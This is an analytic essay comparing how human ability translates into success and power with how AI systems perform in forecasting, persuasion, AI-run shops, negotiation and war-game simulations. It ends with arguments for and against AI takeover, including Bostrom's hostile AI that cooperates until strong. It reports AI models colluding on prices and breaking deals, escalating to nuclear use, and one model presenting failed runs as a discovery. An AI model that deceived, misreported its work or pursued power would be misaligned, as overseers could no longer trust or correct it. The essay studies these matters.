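The average player in the National Basketball Association is about 6 feet 7 inches tall. Lewis (2015) observes in *Why the tails come apart* that many thousands of American men are taller than that but don't play in the league. Height helps, but so do speed, skill and practice, and the tallest men are seldom also the fastest, most skilled and most practiced.

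The same thing happens with ability and income. The median chief executive of a large Swedish company was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability, about 0.95 SD above the mean, but in the top 0.1% for income, about 3.1 SD above it. If ability and income follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation r, expected ability is r times income, with both measured in SDs from the mean. That gives r = 0.95 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.3. The table repeats this illustrative calculation for smaller companies, using figures from Adams and colleagues. The ability figures for the two middle groups are estimates from the distribution of scores.

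| Company's assets (kronor) | Share of men the median chief executive outscored in cognitive ability | Share of men he out-earned | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 million | 66% | 87% | 0.37 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 77% | 98.8% | 0.32 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 80% | 99.8% | 0.30 |
| Over 10 billion | 83% | 99.9% | 0.31 |

A single correlation of roughly 0.3 fits all four groups fairly well. So the gap between executives' extraordinary incomes and their merely good test scores doesn't show that ability stops helping near the top. For noncognitive ability, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.46 at the largest companies.

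The gap between success and ability is very wide in the most extreme cases. Suppose ability and success correlate at 0.3 in a city of a million people. The most successful person would be nearly 5 standard deviations above the mean in success, but on average only about 1.5 above it in ability, a level that about 70,000 people would exceed. This person would have roughly a one in 3,000 chance of also being the most able, which is still about 300 times the chance if ability made no difference.

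Marginal Revolution cites the results from Finland and Norway to support the claim that the very top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart. The top 1% of earners averaged 1 SD above the median earner in ability, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.4. With that correlation, people at the one-in-100,000 level of earnings would average about 1.6 SD above the mean in ability, or an IQ of around 124. Most people would call that smart, but about one person in eighteen scores at least that high.

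A joint normal distribution also predicts that average ability will rise faster and faster towards the highest earnings percentiles, as Terviö found in Finland, rather than level off, as it did in Sweden. If the Swedish plateau is real, something besides the usual mismatch between the highest earners and the most able must be weakening the link between ability and earnings among the best-paid men.

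The Finnish link was even stronger at the top than this model predicts. Under the model, the middle half of men's scores should span about the same range at every level of earnings. In Finland that range was about 1.5 SD among men in the lower half of earnings but only 0.9 SD among the top earners. Part of the narrowing may come from the test, which had a maximum score, so it couldn't fully distinguish among the most able men.

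All this depends on ability following something like a bell curve, in which nobody is very far ahead of the next person. If one contestant were far more able than everyone else, they would usually also be the most successful. This matters for any comparison between people and machines.

### Who enters, and who never tries

Like physicists, able people in general may be rare among the powerful because few of them compete for power. As an illustration, suppose a town has 1,000 very able adults and 9,000 others. Only 2% of the very able run for office, against 10% of the rest, but those who run are twice as likely to win:

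| | Run | Chance of winning | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very able | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 10% | 90 |

The very able make up 10% of the town and only 4% of its officeholders, although ability doubles a candidate's chances.

Many of the Swedes who score highest for cognitive ability become doctors. In the data from Adams and colleagues, 28% of doctors were in the top band, which contained about 2,600 doctors and only 25 large-company chief executives.

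Samuli Knüpfer, one of the study's authors, suggested in Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company* that many of the cleverest people may not think the money is worth the pressure and uncertainty of being a chief executive. The study gives reason to doubt this, because among men with better traits than the median large-company chief executive, only 5% worked in medicine, while a third had gone into corporate management.

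Researchers can use records of losing candidates to distinguish a lack of interest in running from a lack of advantage among those who run. In Swedish municipal elections, more able candidates won more often.

### Studying only the winners

Researchers who study only successful people can find a negative link between two traits that both help. Suppose half the people in a town are clever, half are well connected, and the two traits are unrelated. Anyone with at least one trait succeeds. Of every 100 people, 25 succeed with both, 25 through cleverness alone and 25 through connections alone. All the successful people without connections are clever, but only half of those with connections are. Among successful people, the correlation between cleverness and connections is −0.5, although the two are unrelated in the town as a whole.

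Statisticians call this collider bias or Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) traces the idea to Sewall Wright's work in 1921.

Luck weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In another illustration, ability and connections are unrelated, and each correlates with success at 0.5. Together they explain half the variation in success, and luck explains the rest. Among the top 1% in success, ability and connections correlate at about −0.3, and the correlation between ability and success falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Ability scores in this group are still 88% as spread out as in the population, so the Thorndike correction, which adjusts for reduced spread, would raise the estimate only from 0.18 to 0.20, far below the true 0.5.

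This problem is central to a recent dispute about child prodigies. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed evidence on more than 34,000 top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. They found that the world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults are nearly 90% different people. Among top adult performers, the best had tended to perform worse than the others when young.

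Early performance can still be a useful predictor despite the 90% figure. Güllich and colleagues report a similar figure for athletes, finding that 82% of junior internationals never compete at that level as adults. The other 18% do, and they make up 28% of adult internationals. An ordinary teenager's chance of competing internationally as an adult is far below 18%.

The negative link among the best adults is more controversial. In a reply quoted in Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (2025), Michel Nivard argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that the reversal among elite performers is "the mechanical consequence of selection". The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports this view with simulations and with records that follow chess players and athletes over time. It reports that the results depend heavily on who remains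 in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

Güllich and his co-authors may still be right about how champions develop, and early specialisation may do some harm. To find out, researchers would have to follow everyone who took up chess, including those who gave up at 15. If early success predicts adult success across that whole group and the link turns negative only among champions, selection is enough to explain the negative link.

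### One round or a hundred

A small advantage shows up reliably only when people compete many times. Suppose a stronger player has a 60% chance of winning each round, and whoever wins most rounds wins the match:

| Length of match | Stronger player's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 60% |
| Best of 5 | 68% |
| Best of 21 | 83% |
| Best of 101 | 98% |

A trader who is right 50.75% of the time, the rate Mercer gave for Renaissance, would need about 19,000 equal and independent trades to have the same 98% chance of being right more often than wrong. A politician may run in only half a dozen elections in a lifetime, and few generals command in more than one or two wars.

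If luck in single contests is hiding an advantage, averaging over more contests should reveal it. Averaging made little difference in a study of Swedish chief executives' pay. When Adams and colleagues used at least four years of records on each executive who had changed companies, the share of the variation in pay that ability, height and age explained rose only from 9% to 11%. Year-to-year luck therefore can't be the main reason these traits are only weakly linked to pay, although a stroke of luck that shaped a whole career would not average out.

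Repetition also helps only those who can survive a loss. If one defeat ends the contest, a player with a 60% chance of winning each round survives ten rounds less than 1% of the time. LTCM, for example, ran short of capital before many of the price gaps it had bet on closed.

### When better reasoning adds little

Reasoning may also matter less in some contests than its admirers think. Some events are very hard to foresee because small errors grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed this in 1963 with a simple model of moving air, in which tiny differences at the start led to completely different weather. Suppose the error in a political forecast doubles every month. Someone who starts with information 1,000 times as accurate as a rival's can forecast only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

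Human lives are hard to predict too. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how American children and their families were doing when the children were 15. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% for outcomes such as eviction. They were only slightly more accurate than a simple formula that used four facts. Information nobody had recorded may have made better predictions possible, but more sophisticated analysis of the existing records improved them very little.

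A long forecasting record can distinguish bad luck from real unpredictability. A good forecaster who has merely been unlucky will beat average ones over enough questions, but if the events are unpredictable, the best forecasters will do no better than average ones even over thousands of questions. The gap between the best and average forecasters should shrink as they forecast further ahead.

An opponent can also limit how much a player gains by reasoning well. Suppose someone plays rock in 40% of games of rock-paper-scissors, and paper and scissors in 30% each. A rival who notices this and always plays paper will win 40% of games and lose 30%. If the first player switches to choosing among all three at random with equal probability, the rival loses this advantage and can't regain it by reasoning better. Von Neumann's 1928 theorem shows that safe strategies of this kind exist in every two-player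 game with a finite number of options in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But nobody has worked out the safe strategy for a game as complicated as chess, so the better reasoner can keep winning.

Firms and governments can also copy a clever rival or hire the same advisers. The advantage should then start large and fade as others catch up. The American telephone companies fit this pattern, since their executives' backgrounds predicted where the companies competed much better in 1998 than in 2002.

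### Early luck that lasts

Success often makes further success easier, so a lucky start can matter for decades. A famous model called Pólya's urn shows how strong this effect can be. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each turn, you draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour. After many draws, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the colours stand for two equally able rivals who started level, then half the time one of them ends up with more than three-quarters of the balls.

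Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. Robert K. Merton introduced the second term in 1968 to describe how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Keuschnigg and colleagues predicted the Swedish plateau from theories in which cumulative advantage and social background matter more than cognitive ability among the highly successful. Adams and colleagues suggest that someone who gets a valuable internship by luck could advance too quickly for an abler but less experienced rival to catch up.

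In the best-known experiment on this, in 2006, Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants couldn't see other people's choices. The rest were split into eight separate groups and saw how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. One song that ranked 26th among the people who chose independently came first in one group and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but it did not reliably predict which song would win.

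Very close elections offer similar evidence about power, because a candidate who wins by a few votes is probably no abler than the one who loses. In 2008 the economist David Lee compared narrow winners and losers in elections to the US House of Representatives. A party that had barely won a seat received about 8 percentage points more of the vote at the next election than a party that had barely lost one. If initial ability were all that mattered, both groups should have done about equally well.

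### Trust, office and allies

Other people's consent can matter more than the quality of a plan. Suppose a clever minister has a plan that would work 90% of the time, but five colleagues must all agree to it, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing. All five agree 33% of the time, so the minister succeeds 29% of the time. A duller minister has a plan that would work only 60% of the time, but the colleagues trust this minister, so each has a 95% chance of agreeing. The duller minister succeeds 46% of the time.

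In *Presidential Power* (1960), the political scientist Richard Neustadt argued that even American presidents get little done by giving orders, because the people they need have jobs, voters and interests of their own. Neustadt recalled President Truman predicting that Eisenhower, the general about to succeed him, would sit at his desk telling people to do things, "and nothing will happen".

A good reasoner may also be good at winning trust, so some of the credit for having allies may belong to reasoning. Researchers can partly separate a person's ability from the power of a position by following the same person into and out of office, since someone's reasoning hardly changes on the day they leave. When Cummings left Downing Street, for example, officials no longer had to return his calls, though he was presumably as clever as he had been the week before.

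## How do AI systems perform in competitive settings?

An AI model starts with no office, fame or allies, so its results in a contest depend mainly on its abilities and the tools people give it. Researchers can also enter the same model in the same contest many times, which they can't do with a politician.

The best models now reason formally at a level few people have ever reached. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) took 88 hours in September 2026 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The agents proved that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof. OpenAI and the mathematician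 Tristan Buckmaster disagree about where the method came from.

### Forecasting real events

Of all the practical skills that researchers have measured, forecasting has come closest to this standard. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly puts a team of bots against ten professional human forecasters on the same questions about real events, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in early 2026. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

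100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the bots gave it 70% and the professionals 80%, the bots score about −13. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
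| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means a difference of about 0.3%, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found far too small to distinguish from luck. Even so, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

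AI systems have also been compared with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuous test of AI forecasting. Some of its questions are generated from data such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. The institute had earlier projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI would catch up around November.

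The superforecasters last made forecasts for this test in 2024, so they and the newest AI systems have never answered the same questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the comparison for this reason. The firm has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) also pointed out in the spring that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. By July, Cassi's system ranked slightly above them on those questions too. The Metaculus results don't rely on an old human baseline and show much the same thing, so the newest AI systems and the superforecasters are probably now close on ordinary questions.

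Being as accurate as a superforecaster may not be enough to make money. On market questions, ForecastBench gives each entrant the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a post on a forecasting forum, calculated that 442 entrants would have done better by copying that price, and that none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. These two may be about equally accurate partly because neither adds much to what traders already know. The founders of forecasting start-ups made much bolder claims about their profits in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, but those claims are self-reported.

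AI forecasters are weaker on the questions that matter most to someone choosing what to do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. The institute is now testing models on Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI, as superforecasters do. In the summer of 2026, the top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

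### Changing people's minds

A candidate has to persuade people as well as predict them, and AI has been good at persuasion in experiments. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive set-up moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among those who initially disagreed. It persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, nearly 30% of which were inaccurate.

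More powerful models were somewhat more persuasive, but how developers trained and instructed a model mattered more. Building a model with ten times the computing power was associated with an increase in persuasion of only about 1.6 points. Training specifically for persuasion increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. A model can therefore become much better at reasoning without becoming much more persuasive.

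People's views of candidates are harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 6,000 people before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of campaign advertisements in the two previous presidential elections. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points.

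Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4, a model from 2023. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a person.

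The people in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, usually for payment. A campaign has to find people who will listen, so its effect on the whole electorate is

share of voters who take part × average effect on each.

If 2% of Trump voters talked to a pro-Harris chatbot, a 3.9-point effect on them would move the whole group by less than a tenth of a point. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the cost of reaching people. They estimated that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 on chatbots for each voter it persuaded, compared with about $100 using traditional methods, but they thought traditional methods were then much easier to use on a large scale.

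Evidence from real influence campaigns is consistent with this. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Iranian operators posted AI-written comments on social media, which appeared to attract little attention. They did better when they invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Russian operators set up a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. In both campaigns the more successful methods relied on the credibility of a newspaper or a research centre. However, OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects, and the most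 skilful operators may be the hardest to catch.

### Running a business

Since 2025 several companies have let AI agents run real shops. The best documented is a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people filled the shelves. At first the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

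Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second attempt with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, instead of guessing.

But customers could still easily exploit Claudius. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that a department had voted on a name for the shop's new chief executive. Claudius then announced that a different employee had been elected to run the business. It also nearly agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal ran a similar machine in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the AI started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

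Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of these mistakes because it was trained to be helpful and so acted like a friend to its customers. This weakness has little to do with reasoning ability. Unlike a chess program, which can assume that its opponent wants to beat it, a shopkeeper has to work out which customers are honest.

AI-run shops were still struggling in late 2026. In San Francisco, an AI called Luna runs Andon Labs' store. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. A month later the store was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In Stockholm, an AI called Mona runs a café that makes fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a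 Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that on many days Mona's computing costs are at least as high as the café's takings. Many shops and cafés with human managers also fail, and neither experiment included a similar business run by a person.

Simulations give a better comparison. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs, which designed the test, estimates that a person with a strong strategy could finish with about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five runs, about 18% of that estimate and the best result at the time, according to TechFeed. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, averaged just over $8,000. An ordinary person might do much worse than the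 $63,000 estimate.

The ranking changed when Andon Labs had three models run rival vending machines on the same simulated street, where they could email one another under human names. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with about $3,200. The models quickly tried to fix prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke eleven agreements and still didn't win, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. One round can't show whether breaking agreements helps a model win.

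AI models don't need customers' trust to trade in financial markets, but their results there have still been uneven. In autumn 2025 the start-up Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which it gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts. After about two weeks Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four had lost between 31% and 63%. Even Renaissance's traders were right only slightly more than half the time, so two weeks of trading is far too short to separate skill from luck.

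Yu, Li and You (2025) ran a longer trading test with more models, *LiveTradeBench*, in which 21 models managed simulated portfolios at live market prices for 50 days. Models with high scores on a popular leaderboard of general ability didn't reliably earn more. Both trading tests used models from 2025, which are much weaker than today's.

### Negotiation and war

Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, was the first AI to compete well with people in a game of negotiation. In Diplomacy, a board game, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then move their armies and fleets simultaneously, so each depends on promises that the others are free to break. Meta's paper *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and won 25.8% of the available points on average,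 more than twice the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy, combined a planning program, which calculated moves and predicted what the other players would do, with a language model that wrote messages to fit the plan. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games between Cicero and people. They concluded that it won mainly through better tactics and was much less good at deceiving and persuading, although its earlier results had seemed to show that a machine could win through alliances. A player who is good enough at calculating moves and predicting what others will do can win at Diplomacy without writing especially good messages.

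Since then, researchers have mostly tested general-purpose models against each other. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people from around the world to write instructions for AI negotiators, then ran about 180,000 simulated negotiations between them. Agents with friendly instructions did better overall, largely as theories of human negotiation predict. Dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share of what the two sides had to divide.

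In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees and made 186 deals. In parallel versions of the market, employees represented by a stronger model got better prices on average, and those with a weaker one generally didn't notice they were doing worse. This is some of the more direct evidence that greater general ability helps an AI trade real goods, although the buyers and sellers were colleagues with little reason to cheat one another.

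All the evidence on how AI systems handle military crises comes from simulations. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, working in teams, and to several language models. The models broadly agreed with the experts about what to do, but they could be more aggressive, and small changes in the scenario affected them more.

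In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model backed down completely, and threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, much as in Vietnam. No human teams played the same crises, so it isn't clear whether people would have been more careful. Human players in a war game don't face real destruction either, and the rules of a game can make escalation look like the way to win.

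### Do more agents make a better strategist?

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes problem. Whether this helps depends heavily on the task. When a problem needs only one correct answer that a computer can check, extra attempts are very valuable. If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

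1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

Extra agents help much less when nobody can immediately tell which answer is right and the team has to average its judgements. Suppose the errors of n agents are equally spread out, and any two of them correlate at ρ. The variance of the team's error, as a fraction of one agent's, is then

ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n.

If the correlation between agents' errors is 0.5, averaging over ten agents reduces the variance to 0.55 times that of a single agent, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it only to 0.50 times. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the correlation between their errors may be high.

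In forecasting tournaments, the benefit of combining bots' forecasts runs out quickly, and adding a weak forecaster can reduce accuracy more than the extra opinion improves it. In the spring 2026 contest, the top bot scored −4.51 against the professionals on its own, while teams of two to ten good bots scored around −2. In the summer contest, all 274 bots together scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten's −0.26.

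Two AI agents made similar mistakes in Anthropic's shop. Anthropic appointed one, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to make the other, Claudius, more disciplined. Cash cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model. A third agent, which only designed merchandise such as T-shirts, was more useful, probably because its job was clearly separate.

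Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team. A team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which agents can easily divide among themselves. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) examines why teams of AI agents sometimes act less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on, as people in groups often do. Letting the agents discuss and criticise each other's work didn't reliably help. Teams acted more safely when researchers named one agent as safety lead or had a coordinator publish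 a safety specification for the whole team.

In *Worse Together* (November 2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four situations in which people share a limited resource. The group did worse when each person had their own AI agent than when one agent served everybody.

### Has practical skill kept up with formal reasoning?

As AI systems have improved at formal reasoning, their practical skill has also risen, but much more in some tasks than in others. In July 2025, AI first reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Fourteen months later, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. The table shows results on three practical tests over roughly the same period.

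| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, bots against professionals | −20.0 (second quarter of 2025) | −0.26 (summer 2026) | 0 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | About $8,000 (early 2026) | $11,182 (July 2026) | About $63,000, estimated |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (2025) | 15.8% (2026) | A paid professional's work |

The last row comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare an AI's work with what a professional delivered for the same project. They rated Claude Fable 5's work at least as good in 15.8% of projects, about six times the best result when the test first appeared.

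These tests measure different things in different units, so they can't show that one skill grew exactly twice as fast as another. A better check is whether models that are equally good at formal tasks are also equally good at practical ones. Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI, did something close to this in November 2026, when it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research and analysing data, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees.

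*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that no model met the standard on any of Epoch's tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Some of that gap may reflect how well each model suits these tasks, but it suggests that benchmark scores miss a good deal of what makes a model useful at work. Models are uneven even within technical subjects. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found that an earlier OpenAI model set a record in mathematics but trailed a Claude model at programming.

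In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round of Epoch's test. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra, which had just set a record in mathematics, designed an experiment on other AI models and gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about those models' abilities.

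Such mistakes can keep people from trusting a model with a task long after it has learned most of it, because someone still has to find and fix each error. Once errors are rare enough, that can change abruptly. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

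## What does the human evidence imply about AI and power?

An AI that draws Epoch's charts has no power over anyone. Barak and Edelman, who argued from Swedish test scores that leaders aren't the cleverest people, expect this to continue, with AI doing more and more of the work while people stay in charge. Other writers also expect AI to become more capable, but think people will lose control.

### Why sceptics doubt that AI would take over

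Barak and Edelman accept that AI will become far better than people at processing information. They divide tasks by how soon someone can judge the result. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can be sure that a company's ten-year strategy is good until the company has tried it. In their terms, short-term AI does the first kind of work, while long-term AI pursues plans of its own over years. Their argument has four steps:

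1. An AI that wanted to take over the world would need a plan that lasted years and involved a great many people.
2. Its opponents would be people with powerful short-term AI, not people as they are now.
3. The further ahead anyone plans, the less superior reasoning helps, because small uncertainties grow until a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule.
4. A long-term AI would therefore have no overwhelming advantage over people with short-term AI.

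Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The human can ask an adviser to justify each decision by a measurable result, such as the market share gained by selling at a loss. The AI chief executive might choose a strategy that nobody could explain except by listing a huge tree of moves and replies, and the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do so, or that such strategies would work in a world as unpredictable as ours.

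The third step fits what we know about weather forecasts and forecasting tournaments. But people can make long-term plans without predicting the years ahead. A farmer who can't predict next summer's rain can still build a reservoir. Similarly, an AI could collect money, computers and allies because they are useful in most possible futures, and revise its plans every day. One reader of the essay pointed out that an AI would need only one kind of plan that people couldn't match.

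Chess casts some doubt on the second step. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat programs playing alone, as Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote. Programs then improved so much that the human partner probably became unnecessary. If running a company went the same way, the human chief executive would add nothing to the first firm.

Barak and Edelman also thought that long-term plans would be hard to teach. Suppose an AI learns only from its final results, and each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the whole task. It completes 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time, so it almost never has a success to learn from. If the chance of such a mistake falls to 0.1%, it completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time. More reliable models can therefore learn much longer tasks. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem was a very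 long task, but it was a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition because a computer could check the proof.

Patel is sceptical for a different reason. He argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president great authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about power because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. He adds that training an AI to write code mostly improves skills that have little to do with power, though he accepts that a machine could also have a politician's skills and drives.

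Other sceptics expect people to have plenty of time to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on a 2025 paper he wrote with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and spreading those products through the economy. He and Kapoor expect the spread to take decades, with people increasingly working on specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. They think AI should be compared with people who have AI tools, and that it isn't clearly more intelligent than they are.

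Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting part still holds, but barely, because the best bots had matched Metaculus's professionals by the summer of 2026. The persuasion part remains untested by the persuasion experiments, which measured changes of opinion, an easier thing to achieve.

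*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their paper, objects that they conclude too quickly from AI's gradual effects that it resembles earlier technologies. This seems right. Slow adoption would give people more time to prepare, but it wouldn't determine who is in control in the end.

### Why others expect AI to win

Bostrom answers the sceptics by arguing that a machine with only the first of his six superpowers, the ability to improve AI, could use it to acquire the other five, so it wouldn't need to start out as a good politician. Barak and Edelman reply that if progress depends mainly on computing power, a machine can't improve itself very far just by rewriting its own software. AI already contributes to its own development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that Claude wrote over 90% of the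 company's code in September and was speeding up work on the next model. But this doesn't show how far AI would improve without more hardware.

Bostrom also thought that a hostile AI would cooperate while it was weak and act against people only once it was strong enough to win. If he is right, people's trust would be a poor safeguard, because a hostile AI could earn it by being useful.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a superintelligence to a chess program. A beginner can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. So they think it is a mistake to demand a detailed account of how an AI would defeat us. The Aztecs, who had never seen a gun, couldn't have listed the ways the Spanish might kill them.

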